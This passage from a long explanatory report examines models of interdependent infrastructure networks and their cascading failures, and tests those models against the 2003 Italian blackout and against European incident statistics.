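He also applied the method to real data. Networks of human proteins, and of nerve cells in a roundworm, declined gradually even though less than 10% of the links were shared in five of the six pairs. The few shared links joined nodes that held the rest together, so counting them alone would have been misleading. Pairs made from the domestic routes of Delta, American and United in January 2014 collapsed abruptly, but the jump was smaller than in random networks because both layers included routes between the major airports.

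We can learn little from the airline result about how air travel fails, because the calculation counts an airport as working only if both airlines connect it to the rest, while a real airport can stay open with one. The finding about the role of a shared core still applies.

Overlap makes a cascade milder but a common-cause failure more likely, because a single accident can cut both a power line and the cable that shares its route. The model leaves out this risk.

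### Nodes with their own supply

Valdez and colleagues call nodes without a dependency link autonomous. These nodes make up a share 1 − q of each network, so if they were chosen at random, half of each network would have to be autonomous to remove the jump when there are four links per node. Choosing the best-connected nodes works considerably better, since these hold the giant component together.

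*Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (2016) studies nodes with backup equipment that keeps them running outside the giant component. A reinforced node also supports the nodes still connected to it, whereas an autonomous node protects only itself from losing its partner. For example, a substation with a local power station could support the district around it. The paper finds that reinforcing a small share of nodes is enough to prevent an abrupt collapse.

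The share follows from a small change to the formula for two fully coupled random networks. Let r be the share of nodes reinforced in each network, picked at random and independently. A node now meets the condition in A if it is reinforced there or has a link to a working node, and likewise in B:

S = p × (1 − (1 − r) × exp(−kS))²

The collapse stops being abrupt once the share of reinforced nodes, r, reaches 1 − √e/2 (about 0.18), whatever the mean degree k. With k = 4 and r at that value, 47% of nodes still work at the level of damage that would collapse both networks without reinforcement. The working share then falls smoothly as damage increases, to 13% when half the nodes are removed and 3% when 60% are.

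Far fewer reinforced nodes than autonomous ones are needed because each reinforced node can save a whole connected group. The calculation optimistically assumes that one backup supply can support a group of any size for as long as the failure lasts. A node backed by a diesel generator sized for one building, with two days of fuel, would count as neither reinforced nor permanently autonomous.

Abrupt collapse also depends on the rule that small clusters stop working. Valdez and colleagues describe a model in which any cluster above a minimum size survives, and the collapse is gradual if that minimum is low. Grid operators rely on small working clusters when they split a network into islands to stop a cascade.

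### A laboratory test with superconductors

Researchers cannot deliberately break a power grid and its control network to study how they fail. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) built two coupled networks from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. They stacked two grids of indium oxide strips, each less than a millimetre across. A thin film of aluminium oxide between them blocked electric current but let heat through.

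A segment of a strip counts as working while it is superconducting, and each segment has a slightly different critical temperature. A segment that becomes too warm gains resistance and gives off heat, which warms the segment directly above or below it in the other grid. This heat acts as the dependency link between the two segments. If the second segment also gains resistance, the current in its grid shifts to other segments. Some of these are then overloaded, gain resistance, and heat their counterparts in the first grid.

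When measured separately, each grid gradually lost its superconductivity as it warmed past its own critical temperature, and regained it along the same curve on cooling. When the researchers sent currents of about 15 microamperes or more through both grids at once, the grids lost superconductivity abruptly and at the same time. The grid with the lower critical temperature determined when this happened, so its failure caused the other grid to fail.

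When cooled, the pair became superconducting again only at a lower temperature than the one at which it had failed, a lag called hysteresis. The resistive segments kept one another warm, so reversing the last bit of heating did not restore the system.

A larger current made the coupling stronger because it produced more heat. In simulations fitted to the measurements, the grids each changed gradually when the coupling was weak and jumped together when it was strong. At intermediate strengths, the weaker grid lost part of its superconductivity gradually and then lost the rest abruptly.

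The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works outside the equations. The films had no programmed all-or-nothing link, yet two systems that each changed gradually still failed together in one jump. But the experiment doesn't give q or the dependency length for a real grid and its control network. The films also suit the theory unusually well, because current can cross them without resistance only along an unbroken superconducting path. Valdez and colleagues write that the 2010 model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, since a grid can split into separate parts without failing. Infrastructure also has operators, who can shed load or start a generator during a cascade.

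### The follow-up experiments and simulations

Abrupt change can occur without a second network. In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) sent larger currents through a single grid, and it also changed abruptly and with hysteresis. Heat from one segment reached others in the same grid, so the one network had both connectivity and dependence.

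To check that heat was responsible, the researchers compared a grid on glass with one on silicon, which carries heat away far better at these temperatures. At 1 microampere both grids changed gradually. At 100 microamperes the grid on glass changed abruptly while the one on silicon still changed gradually, and at 170 microamperes both changed abruptly. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the original experiment, because the researchers changed the dependence without changing the grid's design. The result also means a single sector could collapse abruptly if its own parts depend on one another, for example through overloads.

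The film experiments had not tested the effect of dependency length. Gross and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that experiments had covered only separate grids and pairs with long-range coupling. They proposed heating small spots to look for the spreading holes that theory predicts at intermediate distances.

In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (October 2026), Yadid, Gross and colleagues simulated grids of 100 by 100 segments and varied how far heat spread through them. When heat spread only a short distance, the change was gradual. At intermediate distances, a patch formed in one place and then expanded. At long distances, there was a long plateau and then a jump, with segments changing all over the grid. The lattice models predict these types of collapse, although here the patches grew first across the direction of the current and only later along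 it.

In one experiment, long-range dependence made the system slightly more stable, contrary to those models. When the researchers warmed pairs of coupled grids, the pair with long-range heat coupling stayed superconducting up to a slightly higher temperature than the pair in which heat stayed close to its source. A segment that fails pushes current onto its neighbours, which makes them the most likely to fail next. Heat that stays nearby warms those same segments, while heat that spreads across the whole grid adds very little to any one of them. Yadid and colleagues present the result as proof that such stabilisation is possible in one particular setup.

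The lattice models assume that a dependency link has its full strength at any length. That is reasonable for a server with a single source of power, whether the source is next door or 500 km away, but less reasonable for a disturbance that many nodes share. If a port closes and its freight spreads over twenty others, each may have room for its share, but two neighbouring ports might not have room for all of it.

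## When a link between networks prevents failures

The twenty ports can help one another because each has room for some of a neighbour's freight. A dependency link, by contrast, does nothing until a node stops, and then it stops another node, so more coupling can only do harm in models built from these links. Companies usually pay for real links because they are useful, and some researchers have included that benefit in their models. In one model the links carry load to a network with spare capacity, and in another they carry orders that can halt a cascade.

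### Links that share load

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, started from the sandpile model, which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. The grains of sand stand for load, such as power on a grid. The rule is as follows:

1. One unit of load lands on a random node.
2. If the node now holds as many units as it has links, it topples, which means that it sends one unit along each link.
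3. Any neighbour that fills up as a result topples too.
4. When no node is full, the next unit of load arrives.

Each unit also has a small chance of vanishing on the way, since otherwise the network would fill up.

A node with three links holds zero, one or two units about equally often, so a new unit topples it one time in three. When it topples, it sends out three units, which on average topple one more node. Most cascades therefore die out quickly, but a few run through almost the whole network.

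Brummitt and colleagues asked, in effect, whether a network in this state should connect to another. They simulated two random networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three links per node, and gave some nodes an extra link to the other network. As the share of linked nodes rose from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from one node in each network to 150, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by about 70%. With more links than that, the chance rose again.

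The first links help because they carry some load out of the network where a cascade starts. At a share of 0.075, a toppling node causes an average of 0.981 further topplings in its own network and 0.019 in the other. This small loss adds up over the many rounds of a large cascade. If no load came back, the average number of topplings per round in the original network would fall from 1 to 0.39 after fifty rounds. The second network usually absorbs the load it receives, because most cascades there are small as well.

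Adding too many links reverses the benefit, because load that has left a network easily returns and cascades that begin in the other network spread into it. Each new link also raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so both networks hold more load, which can feed a larger cascade.

Extra links inside a single network did not have the same benefit in the simulations. The researchers also ran the model on two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. The largest cascades within one grid shrank as the number of connecting lines rose from zero to eight and then to sixteen.

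### Why each owner's best choice can be worse for all

Suppose each network's owner wants to avoid large cascades in their own network and doesn't care about those in the other. Both owners would add links until the share reached 0.075. Each would then have fewer large cascades, but the largest cascades across the two networks combined would grow.

That growth is modest, and in the model it comes from the extra capacity and the load that fills it, while the connection itself hardly matters. In a test with 1,000 nodes per network, raising the share of linked nodes from 0.005 to 0.1 added about 205 topplings to each of the largest cascades, close to the 190 units of capacity that the new links had added. When nodes instead swapped an internal link for an external one, which left capacity unchanged, the difference was about one toppling. Real owners can rarely separate the connection from the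 capacity, since they often build a new line to carry more power.

A companion paper, *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks*, finds that cascades that are large in both networks at once are more frequent in a linked pair than in two separate networks. An owner who wants to protect one network should add links, but a regulator who most fears a joint failure should remove some.

The owners may also disagree about how much to link their networks. If one network has three links per node and the other four, the weaker one does best with a linked share of about 0.05 and the stronger one with about 0.3. Each link joins both networks, so the owners can't both get the share they prefer. Cascades that arrive from the stronger network are also larger on average, which gives the weaker network's owner a reason to build more capacity. Brummitt and colleagues warn that this could lead to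 an arms race in capacity.

The same trade-off appears in a model with quite different rules. *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues, 2015) describes two grids that can replace each other, such as gas and electricity, which can both heat a home. When a line fails, part of its load moves to the other grid, and the surviving lines in the first grid share the rest equally.

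The equations are simple enough to solve for an example. Suppose line capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the load from failed lines moves to the other grid, and grid 2 carries a light load of 0.15 per line. On its own, either grid would collapse at a load of 0.25 per line.

| Load per line on grid 1 | Without coupling | With coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Both keep working | Both keep working |
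| 0.28 | Grid 1 collapses | Both keep working |
| 0.32 | Grid 1 collapses | Both collapse |

In the middle row, the coupling keeps grid 1 from failing. In the bottom row, grid 1 still fails, and the load that the coupling moves across makes grid 2 fail too, though it would otherwise have been safe. Scala and colleagues find that stronger coupling widens both the range of loads at which the two grids are safe and the range at which they fail together, while narrowing the range at which only one fails. If the two grids carry equal loads, coupling changes nothing, because neither has more room than the other.

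*Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures* (2022) reports that networks that share one kind of load, such as passengers who can switch between transport systems, are generally most robust when the coupling between them is of intermediate strength.

### How failures travel through a power grid

All these models simplify how electricity moves. In the sandpile model, load goes only to neighbours, and in the percolation models, a node stops only when it loses its partner or its route to the giant component. On a real grid, power flows along every available path, in proportions set by the laws of electricity. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts to all the parallel paths, and the next line to fail is whichever now exceeds its limit.

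For example, a power station might supply a city over a northern and a southern route, each carrying 50 units and able to carry at most 80. If a line on the northern route trips, the southern route has to carry 100 and trips as well. The two failed lines may be hundreds of kilometres apart, while the substations beside the first line are unharmed.

*Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) cites the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States, in which failures jumped hundreds of kilometres several times. The researchers also simulated the loss of every possible pair of lines or transformers in a model of the Polish grid. Of 4.2 million pairs, only 3,170 caused any further failure. Most components never set off another failure in these simulations, but a few set off many. When the researchers drew a network of which failures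 tend to follow which, it looked nothing like the map of the grid.

Relying only on how a grid is connected can therefore give a poor picture of its weak points. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) reached a similar conclusion earlier by comparing two measures based only on connections with the size of simulated blackouts.

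### The Polish grid with a communication network

The percolation models also leave out a control network's ability to act during a cascade. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) includes both the physics of power flow and a communication network with this ability.

The power grid is a model of Poland's, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. The communication network starts as a copy of the grid, and 10% of its links are then rewired at random. A share q of the grid's nodes are each linked to the communication node at the same place. One communication node is the control centre. Once every simulated minute, it collects measurements from all the grid nodes it can reach, calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends orders to make those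 cuts.

The researchers compared three variants of this model with a purely topological model, which follows Buldyrev's rules and has no power flows or orders. In the main comparison, they removed a random 5% of the grid's nodes, about 119 substations, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured robustness in the power models as the chance that the grid still served at least half of its original demand, and in the topological model as the chance that the giant component still held more than half of the nodes.

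| Model | When a substation loses power | When a communication node fails | Robustness as q rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely topological | Its communication node fails | Its substation fails | Falls |
| Ideal | Its communication node runs on batteries | This does not arise | Rises |
| Non-ideal | Its communication node may fail | The centre can no longer see or control the substation | Rises, but less |
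| Vulnerable | Its communication node can fail | Generation and demand there disconnect at once | Falls |

In the non-ideal variant, which the published paper renames "Intermediate", the chance that a communication node fails equals the share of local demand that has been cut, so it is 0.5 if the substation has lost half its demand. This roughly represents batteries that may run down or not start. A failed communication node can spread the damage by cutting others off from the control centre. Even so, the orders that got through prevented more failures than the lost ones caused, and the grid did best when every substation had a link.

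Korkali and colleagues repeated the test with four artificial networks in place of the Polish one, including a lattice and a network with hubs. Full coupling made all four more robust in the non-ideal variant and less robust in the topological model. Coupling did harm in the topological model even though the two networks shared most of their links and hubs depended on hubs, both of which soften a collapse in the percolation models.

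Unlike the sandpile model, none of the variants has an intermediate value of q that works best. This makes sense because the links carry orders to reduce demand, which add no load to the network that receives them. There is therefore no point at which adding links causes more failures than it prevents.

In the vulnerable variant, coupling only slightly lowered the average share of demand served, according to the 2014 preprint *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*.

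The simulations assume that the control centre always solves the problem correctly, that substations always obey, and that nobody sends a false measurement or a harmful order. Under those conditions, the simulations show that a link can do more good than harm even when it sometimes fails, but not how good the orders have to be for that to remain true.

### Whether losing control stops the substation

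In the vulnerable variant, a substation stops when it loses contact with the control centre. Korkali and colleagues consider this assumption extreme. Generators have local controls that respond to the grid's frequency without communication, and engineers try to design control systems so that a lost signal does not switch anything off.

Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, make the opposite assumption for a grid already under stress. They argue that a generator can correct a small imbalance without central control, but that after a large one the frequency changes so fast that protective equipment disconnects the generator. They cite the North American blackout of August 2003, in which many generators and lines tripped while operators lacked the information to respond. Under this assumption, a simulated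 grid that depended on its communication network met much less of its demand after a failure than an isolated grid did.

They also found that the loss depended on how the operators shed load. A policy that only relieved overloaded lines stopped working once more than about 10% of the network had failed, because it also cut power to some communication nodes. A second policy identified the nodes that could not be saved, then redistributed power so that every remaining communication node kept its supply. This policy came close to the best possible result in many of their tests.

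The physicists who work on percolation models accept most of this. In their 2020 review, Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, write that if failures in the control system never cause failures in the grid, the control system can only make the grid more robust. If losing a communication node stops a substation, robustness falls as coupling increases, as the topological models predict. The two camps therefore agree on what follows from each assumption. Whether a particular substation stops when it loses control remains an engineering question.

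Even if a substation keeps running when its control system fails, the system could still shut it down by wrongly ordering it to disconnect. The claim that such a system can only help therefore holds only if its orders are sound.

### Links that carry repairs

Some links between networks mainly affect recovery after a failure. Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, point out that a flooded road can keep a repair crew from reaching a power outage, even though it doesn't cause the outage. They recorded more than 5 million power outages in the United States during 2019, including locations and repair times.

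A storm in Texas that September made it possible to separate the effect of flooded roads from that of a general shortage of crews. Around Houston, crews took 10 hours or less to repair more than 95% of outages over 30 km from a flooded road, but 40% of outages within 5 km of one took longer. Outages far from the floods took no longer to repair than they did without a storm, so an area-wide shortage of crews cannot explain the delay near the floods.

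Their model makes the repair rate in one network depend on how much of the other is working nearby:

repair rate = normal rate × (1 − α × share of the other network that is down nearby)

In this model, α ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much one network's repairs depend on the other network. If α is 1 and the other network is completely down, no repairs happen. Two networks that depend on each other for repairs recover from small damage almost as well as separate ones. After a large enough disaster, however, both can stay down because each needs the other to make its repairs. The networks can therefore collapse together even though no node stops because a node in the other network has stopped.

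### Three questions about a new link

Together, these studies suggest assessing any new link between two networks or sectors by asking what it carries in normal times, what it carries during a failure, and what happens when it is cut.

| Link | In normal times | During a failure | When it is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line between two power grids | Traded power | Spare power, or an overload | Each grid has only its own reserves |
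| Control link to a substation | Measurements and routine orders | Orders to reduce demand or generation | The substation runs on local controls, or it stops |
| Power supply to a server with no battery | Electricity | Nothing that helps | The server stops |
| Road to a damaged power line | Ordinary traffic | Repair crews and parts | Repairs take longer |

The first answer explains why somebody built the link but is little help in judging the risk. The sandpile model and the model by Scala and his co-authors concern the second. In these models, the same line may bring help or an overload, depending on how much spare capacity the other side has. The percolation models deal only with the third, and only in its harshest form, because a link counts towards q only if losing it stops a node at once. A survey that adds up the links between finance, energy, logistics and communications would therefore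 mix links that spread failures with links that contain them.

The answers also depend on conditions at the time. A substation that runs safely on local controls on a quiet afternoon may disconnect within seconds when the lines around it are overloaded, and a neighbouring grid with plenty of spare power in spring may have none during a heatwave. Cutting the link as a test on a quiet day therefore doesn't show what would happen when the grid is under strain.

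## The 2003 Italian blackout compared with the model

Early on Sunday 28 September 2003, Italy lost its connections to the rest of continental Europe's grid while imports were supplying about a quarter of its electricity. Within minutes almost the whole country except Sardinia had no power. According to the official investigations, the grid collapsed with no recorded failure of communications. Communications failures came later, caused by the loss of power, and made it harder to restore supply. Work on interdependent networks often presents the blackout differently, as a case in which power and communications failures caused each other.

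The most detailed account is UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, and its committee included the Swiss and Italian operators whose conduct was in question. The Italian and French energy regulators published the findings of their own inquiry in AEEG and CRE's *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003* (2004). The Swiss electricity companies refused to give the regulators data, so they had to rely on what UCTE and the Swiss government had published about events in Switzerland. The two reports give the same order of line failures but differ on who was at fault.

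### How two line failures cut Italy off

Demand was close to its lowest point of the week, but the lines over the Alps were heavily loaded because foreign power was cheaper than Italian and Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water into reservoirs for later use. At 03:00 Italy was importing 6,951 MW, nearly all of it across its northern border.

The Lukmanier line in Switzerland failed first, at 03:01, while running at about 86% of its capacity. Current heats a line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. This one sagged so close to a tree that current jumped across to it, and protective equipment disconnected the line. Its power immediately shifted to the lines around it.

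Automatic attempts to reconnect the Lukmanier line failed. Operators tried by hand at 03:08, but a safety device blocked them because the phase angle between the line's two ends was 42 degrees, above the device's limit of 30. Grid voltage rises and falls fifty times a second, and the phase angle measures how much later it does so at the receiving end of a heavily loaded route than at the sending end. The angle had grown because the power the line had carried was taking longer routes. The limit exists because reconnecting a line at such a large angle sends a jolt through nearby generators that can damage them.

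Meanwhile the San Bernardino line, also in Switzerland, was carrying about 110% of its capacity. A line can carry an overload briefly because the metal takes time to heat up. UCTE calculated that this one had about 15 minutes before it reached 80°C and sagged further than its design allowed. The operators did not know about this limit. AEEG and CRE add that the Swiss companies calculated sag for lines at 40°C, although they routinely ran the lines much hotter.

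At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, phoned the Rome control room of the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. The cut took effect ten minutes later, but it only brought imports back to about the level agreed in advance. Under its checklist for the loss of this line, ETRANS was supposed to ask Italy to stop its pumps and generate more. According to UCTE, GRTN could have stopped the pumps within about five minutes, and that would have been enough. ETRANS says it told GRTN about the lost line and the overload, but GRTN says it heard only the request for 300 MW, and neither supplied a recording.

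UCTE concluded that before the first failure the grid had met the usual safety rule, N-1, which requires that the loss of any single line not endanger the system. It counted Italy's pumps among the available remedies. AEEG and CRE reject that conclusion because they found no evidence of an agreement that let the Swiss companies rely on those pumps. They also argue that the Swiss companies could have predicted the phase angle a day ahead, and that the attempts to reconnect the line wasted nine minutes. In the scheme of Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, the reliance on Italy's pumps was a logical dependence, because the safety of a Swiss line depended on a decision in Rome that the Swiss companies had no agreed way to request.

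At 03:25, 24 minutes after the first failure, the San Bernardino line also sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. A smaller Swiss line took over much of its power and tripped four seconds later. The remaining lines were too weak to keep Italy's generators turning in step with those in the rest of Europe. As the Italian generators fell behind, power on the border lines swung violently and the voltage in northern Italy collapsed. Protective equipment then disconnected the remaining main lines, about 12 seconds after the San Bernardino line failed.

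### Why the Italian grid collapsed on its own

Separation from the European grid did not make a blackout inevitable. On 20 May 1993, most of Italy split from it in a similar way and was left 4,100 MW short of power. Automatic equipment disconnected pumps and some customers, and the rest of the grid kept running.

In 2003 the shortage was 6,646 MW. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz. Italy's automatic equipment again disconnected pumps and customers, but power stations were shutting down at the same time. UCTE gives these figures for the two and a half minutes after the separation:

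| Change | Power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Imports lost | 6,646 |
| Italian generation lost | 7,532 |
| Pumps disconnected | 3,220 |
| Customers disconnected | 7,710 |
| Extra output from remaining generators, and lower use as the frequency fell | about 1,400 |
| Remaining shortage | about 1,900 |

At 03:28 the frequency fell to 47.5 Hz, the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. Nearly all those still running disconnected, and the grid blacked out. By these figures, keeping about a quarter of the lost Italian generation running would have closed the gap.

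Twenty-one large generating units had shut down before the frequency reached that level. Their owners reported causes such as turbine faults, overheated exhaust gas, low voltage and protective relays set to act too early. UCTE does not list loss of communications among the causes. The relays that disconnected customers did not need communications, because they responded to the frequency itself. About 85% of them worked normally.

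UCTE attributes the early shutdowns mainly to the voltage collapse during the separation, which it considers unforeseeable. Italy's regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, was more critical in a second report, the *Resoconto dell'attività conoscitiva in ordine alla interruzione del servizio elettrico* (2004). It found that the 21 units had apparently broken the connection rules by shutting down too soon. More than three quarters of the distribution companies connected to the national grid had no equipment to disconnect customers automatically.

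Some power stations did depend on the grid itself. Many generators draw the current for their electromagnets from it, and steam plants often use it to power the pumps that feed their boilers. One 119 MW unit shut down for lack of current to its magnets before the frequency reached 47.5 Hz, and three units with boiler failures shut down afterwards. This is dependence within a single network, as in the single superconducting grids of Sallem and colleagues, but here it accounts for only a small part of the loss.

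### Restoring power without full communications

The blackout left about 177 GWh of demand unsupplied. Half the load was back after six and a half hours, 70% after ten hours and 99% after fifteen. The last customers got power back after 18 hours and 12 minutes.

Restoration was slow partly because most power stations need electricity to start. Italy's plan relied on 24 hydroelectric and gas units that could start without the grid, and on thermal units that could keep running to power only their own equipment. This worked at only eight of the 31 thermal units where it was attempted. The Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas found that most of the self-starting units also failed to start. GRTN therefore rebuilt the grid mainly from the north, using power from neighbouring countries.

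Communications failed during this work. The table combines UCTE's log with the regulator's times for when operators lost remote switching, the ability to open and close equipment in distant substations.

| Time | Power grid | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| 03:28 | Collapses | No failure recorded |
| 06:31 | Most of the north-west is live | Rome loses all data from the Florence and northern Rome areas |
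| 08:00 | Nearly all of the north is live | Remote switching becomes unusable |
| 08:50 | Work continues in the centre and south | Rome also loses data from Naples and Palermo |
| 12:03 | Most of the centre is live | Data from Naples return |
| 13:17 | The city of Rome has its supply back | Data from the other areas return |
| 14:40 | Work continues in the south | Remote switching works again |
| 17:00 | The rest of the mainland is live | |
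| 21:40 | Sicily is live | |

The regulator traced the loss of remote switching to telecommunications equipment that had run out of power because its emergency supplies were inadequate. The delay of several hours fits this explanation. The return of data from three areas at 13:17 also fits, because UCTE records the full restoration of supply to Rome in the same minute, although that may be a coincidence.

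GRTN sent staff to substations to operate the equipment by hand, and gave instructions by telephone and satellite. UCTE writes that losing the data from Florence and northern Rome "did not impact too much" on the restoration time, but that the later loss of Naples and Palermo made it harder to coordinate work in the centre and south. The Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas concluded that the loss of remote control had prevented a prompt restoration. Neither body estimated the delay in hours, so its length is uncertain.

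Other problems also slowed recovery in the same regions. The south was furthest from the foreign grids that supplied the first power, and attempts to restart Sicily independently failed. The pumped-storage reservoirs were short of water because the blackout struck before the pumps had finished filling them. High voltages and faulty switches blocked some routes for restoring power. Danziger and Barabási measured the effect of flooded roads in Texas by comparing repairs near the floods with repairs further away. A similar comparison in Italy can't isolate the effect of lost communications, because the areas without communications were also the hardest to restart.

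After the blackout, GRTN and ETRANS installed direct telephone lines that did not rely on any other carrier, and GRTN extended them to its other neighbours. These lines let operators keep talking if the public telephone network fails during a blackout. They would not have prevented the 2003 blackout, because the call at 03:11 got through.

### Where the two-way story comes from

In the 2010 paper that introduced the standard model, Havlin and colleagues write that power station shutdowns during the blackout "directly led" to failures among Internet nodes, and that these failures caused more power stations to break down. They illustrate the cascade on a map of Italy. Each Internet server is linked to the nearest power station, and a single station fails at the start.

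The 2010 paper's source for the blackout is *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, by Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008). The 2008 paper describes a dependence in both directions. The blackout degraded railways, health care, financial services and communications, and the partial failure of communications then impaired the system used to manage the grid. But Rosato and colleagues place that second effect in the "restore phase", after the collapse, and do not report that it shut down any power stations. The 2010 paper treats this difficulty in restarting the grid as a cause of the grid's failure.

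Rosato and colleagues in turn cite a 2004 report by an Italian government working group on critical infrastructure. The group included GRTN, Telecom Italia, the national rail network and the banking association, so it was well placed to know what had happened. However, its report went only to the organisations concerned, according to Merola, Setola and Tucci in *L'attività svolta dal gruppo di lavoro sulla protezione delle infrastrutture critiche informatizzate*. Roberto Setola is also one of Rosato's co-authors, so the claim about recovery comes from someone close to the working group. The reports by UCTE and the regulator independently support that claim, but not the claim about further power stations.

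The simulation by Rosato and colleagues does not supply the missing evidence, because it runs in one direction only. It starts from a model of Italy's 380 kV grid with 310 nodes and 361 lines:

1. The researchers removed one, two or three lines at random.
2. If the remaining lines could not carry the normal load, they cut demand by the smallest total that made the flows possible.
3. They linked each of the 39 nodes of GARR, the network that connects Italian universities and research institutes, to the nearest grid node that supplies customers.
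4. A GARR node switched off if its grid node received less than 75% of its normal power.
5. They then simulated data traffic on the nodes that remained.

Losing less than 1% of the grid's total supply could severely degrade the data network. This can happen if most of the cut falls on a few places and takes their supply below 75%. But some of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the results. They set the delivery time for data to a very high value whenever a failure left any part of GARR unreachable. They also chose the 75% threshold because they lacked a realistic figure, and they write that the work is far from a quantitative assessment.

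In the simulation, a failed GARR node cannot affect the grid. GARR was a research network, but Havlin and colleagues describe the Internet network in their illustration as a control system implicated in the blackout. The simulation also calculates steady flows, so it could not have reproduced a collapse in which generators fell out of step within seconds.

### Whether the blackout supports the model

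The model assumes that a server fails when its power station stops, and that the server's failure then causes another station to fail. The record of the Italian blackout differs from both of these assumptions and from others in the model.

| In the model | In Italy |
|---|---|
| Servers stop as soon as their stations do | The first recorded loss of data came three hours after the collapse |
| Losing a server stops a power station | Power stations shut down because of local faults and protective settings |
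| Failure starts with the loss of nodes | It started with the loss of two heavily loaded lines in another country |
| Only the giant component keeps working | A small area around one southern power station kept its supply |
| Failed nodes stay failed | Operators restored the whole grid within a day |

The order of events is the strongest evidence, because a loss of data at 06:31 cannot have caused a collapse that was over by 03:28. UCTE investigated the grid, not the telephone and data networks, so its log may have missed brief communication faults during those two and a half minutes. Such faults would still have needed some way to shut down power stations, and the causes the owners reported make that unlikely.

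The speed of the collapse isn't evidence of a second network either, because the sudden end came from a rule inside the grid. Italy's grid went from working to almost nothing in two and a half minutes, much as a coupled pair does in the model. But generators disconnected at 47.5 Hz, so a gradual loss of frequency became a total loss of supply once it crossed that threshold.

The blackout is good evidence that a power failure spreads to other services, and reasonable evidence that losing one of those services can slow the return of power. It is not evidence that two-way cascades bring down real grids. But it does not rule out such a cascade in a grid whose power stations need constant instructions, or refute the mathematics, which concerns networks that meet the model's assumptions.

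That feedback resembles the recovery model of Danziger and Barabási, in which two networks can both stay down because each needs the other for repairs. Italy avoided this because it had help from outside the two networks. Neighbouring grids had kept running and could send power across the border, satellite links did not depend on the failed equipment, and staff could drive to a substation and work the switches by hand.

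## How often sectors have failed together in practice

The Italian blackout disrupted railways, banks and telephones, but a single event can't show how often this happens. Sectors have failed together many times, so a joint failure caused by AI agents would not be the first. Most recorded failures seem to stay within one sector, but power cuts and telecommunications faults quite often stop other services, and in 2024 and 2025 single software faults disrupted companies in many sectors on the same day. Failures that pass back and forth between two sectors, as in Buldyrev's model, are much harder to find.

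### Failures counted from news reports

Few public records cover every sector, so researchers in the Netherlands used a database of news reports, updated daily. By June 2009 it contained more than 4,500 serious infrastructure disruptions worldwide. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) searched the European events for failures that had spread from one sector to another. They found that fewer sectors start such cascades than many modelers assume, and that the news hardly ever described a two-way dependence. An earlier count had given the same result when the database was about half as large.

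A year later, some of the same researchers reported that cascades are "not rare" but that most stop quickly (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*). They also reported that cascades follow a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications.

The cascades may stop because their paths run only one way. If a power cut shuts down a supermarket's tills, the failure can't spread back to the grid, because the grid doesn't depend on the tills.

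Van Eeten and his co-authors conclude that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. But a rare two-way failure could do more damage than many short cascades, so their frequency alone doesn't determine how much oversight is worthwhile.

News reports also distort the count. Journalists tend to ignore small faults that stay within one company, which makes cascades look more common than they are. But a story about a blackout seldom lists every business whose servers went down, which makes cascades look rarer. Two-way failures are the most likely to go unnoticed, because finding one usually takes a technical inquiry. In Italy, only the grid operators' own log showed when Rome had lost data from its substations.

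A database of disrupted services can also miss disturbances that spread through prices without interrupting any service, as can happen in a market fall like the 2010 flash crash. These counts end in 2009, before most companies moved their systems to rented cloud servers.

### Reports that companies have to file

Official incident reports are more recent and don't depend on journalists choosing to cover an incident. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes statistics on 10,024 incident reports from 2012 to June 2026, covering computer systems and networks. About 12% of the reports list the failure of a third party, such as a supplier, as a cause.

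ENISA's figures for 2025 cover 1,954 reports, which have 2,060 sector labels in total. Every report has at least one label, so at most 106 reports, or about 5%, can be labelled with more than one sector.

That figure probably understates how often sectors fail together. Companies report on their own services, so a fault that hits a bank, a railway and a hospital can produce three reports that each name one sector. At most five of the 1,508 reports for 2024 name a second sector, although a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and hospitals that July. The increase to as many as 106 in 2025 is more likely due to a change in reporting than to more joint failures, since several of ENISA's categories first appear that year.

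Lendl (2026), of Austria's national computer emergency team, warns that countries may be applying the reporting rules differently. He does not think the numbers are "fit for decision making" yet.

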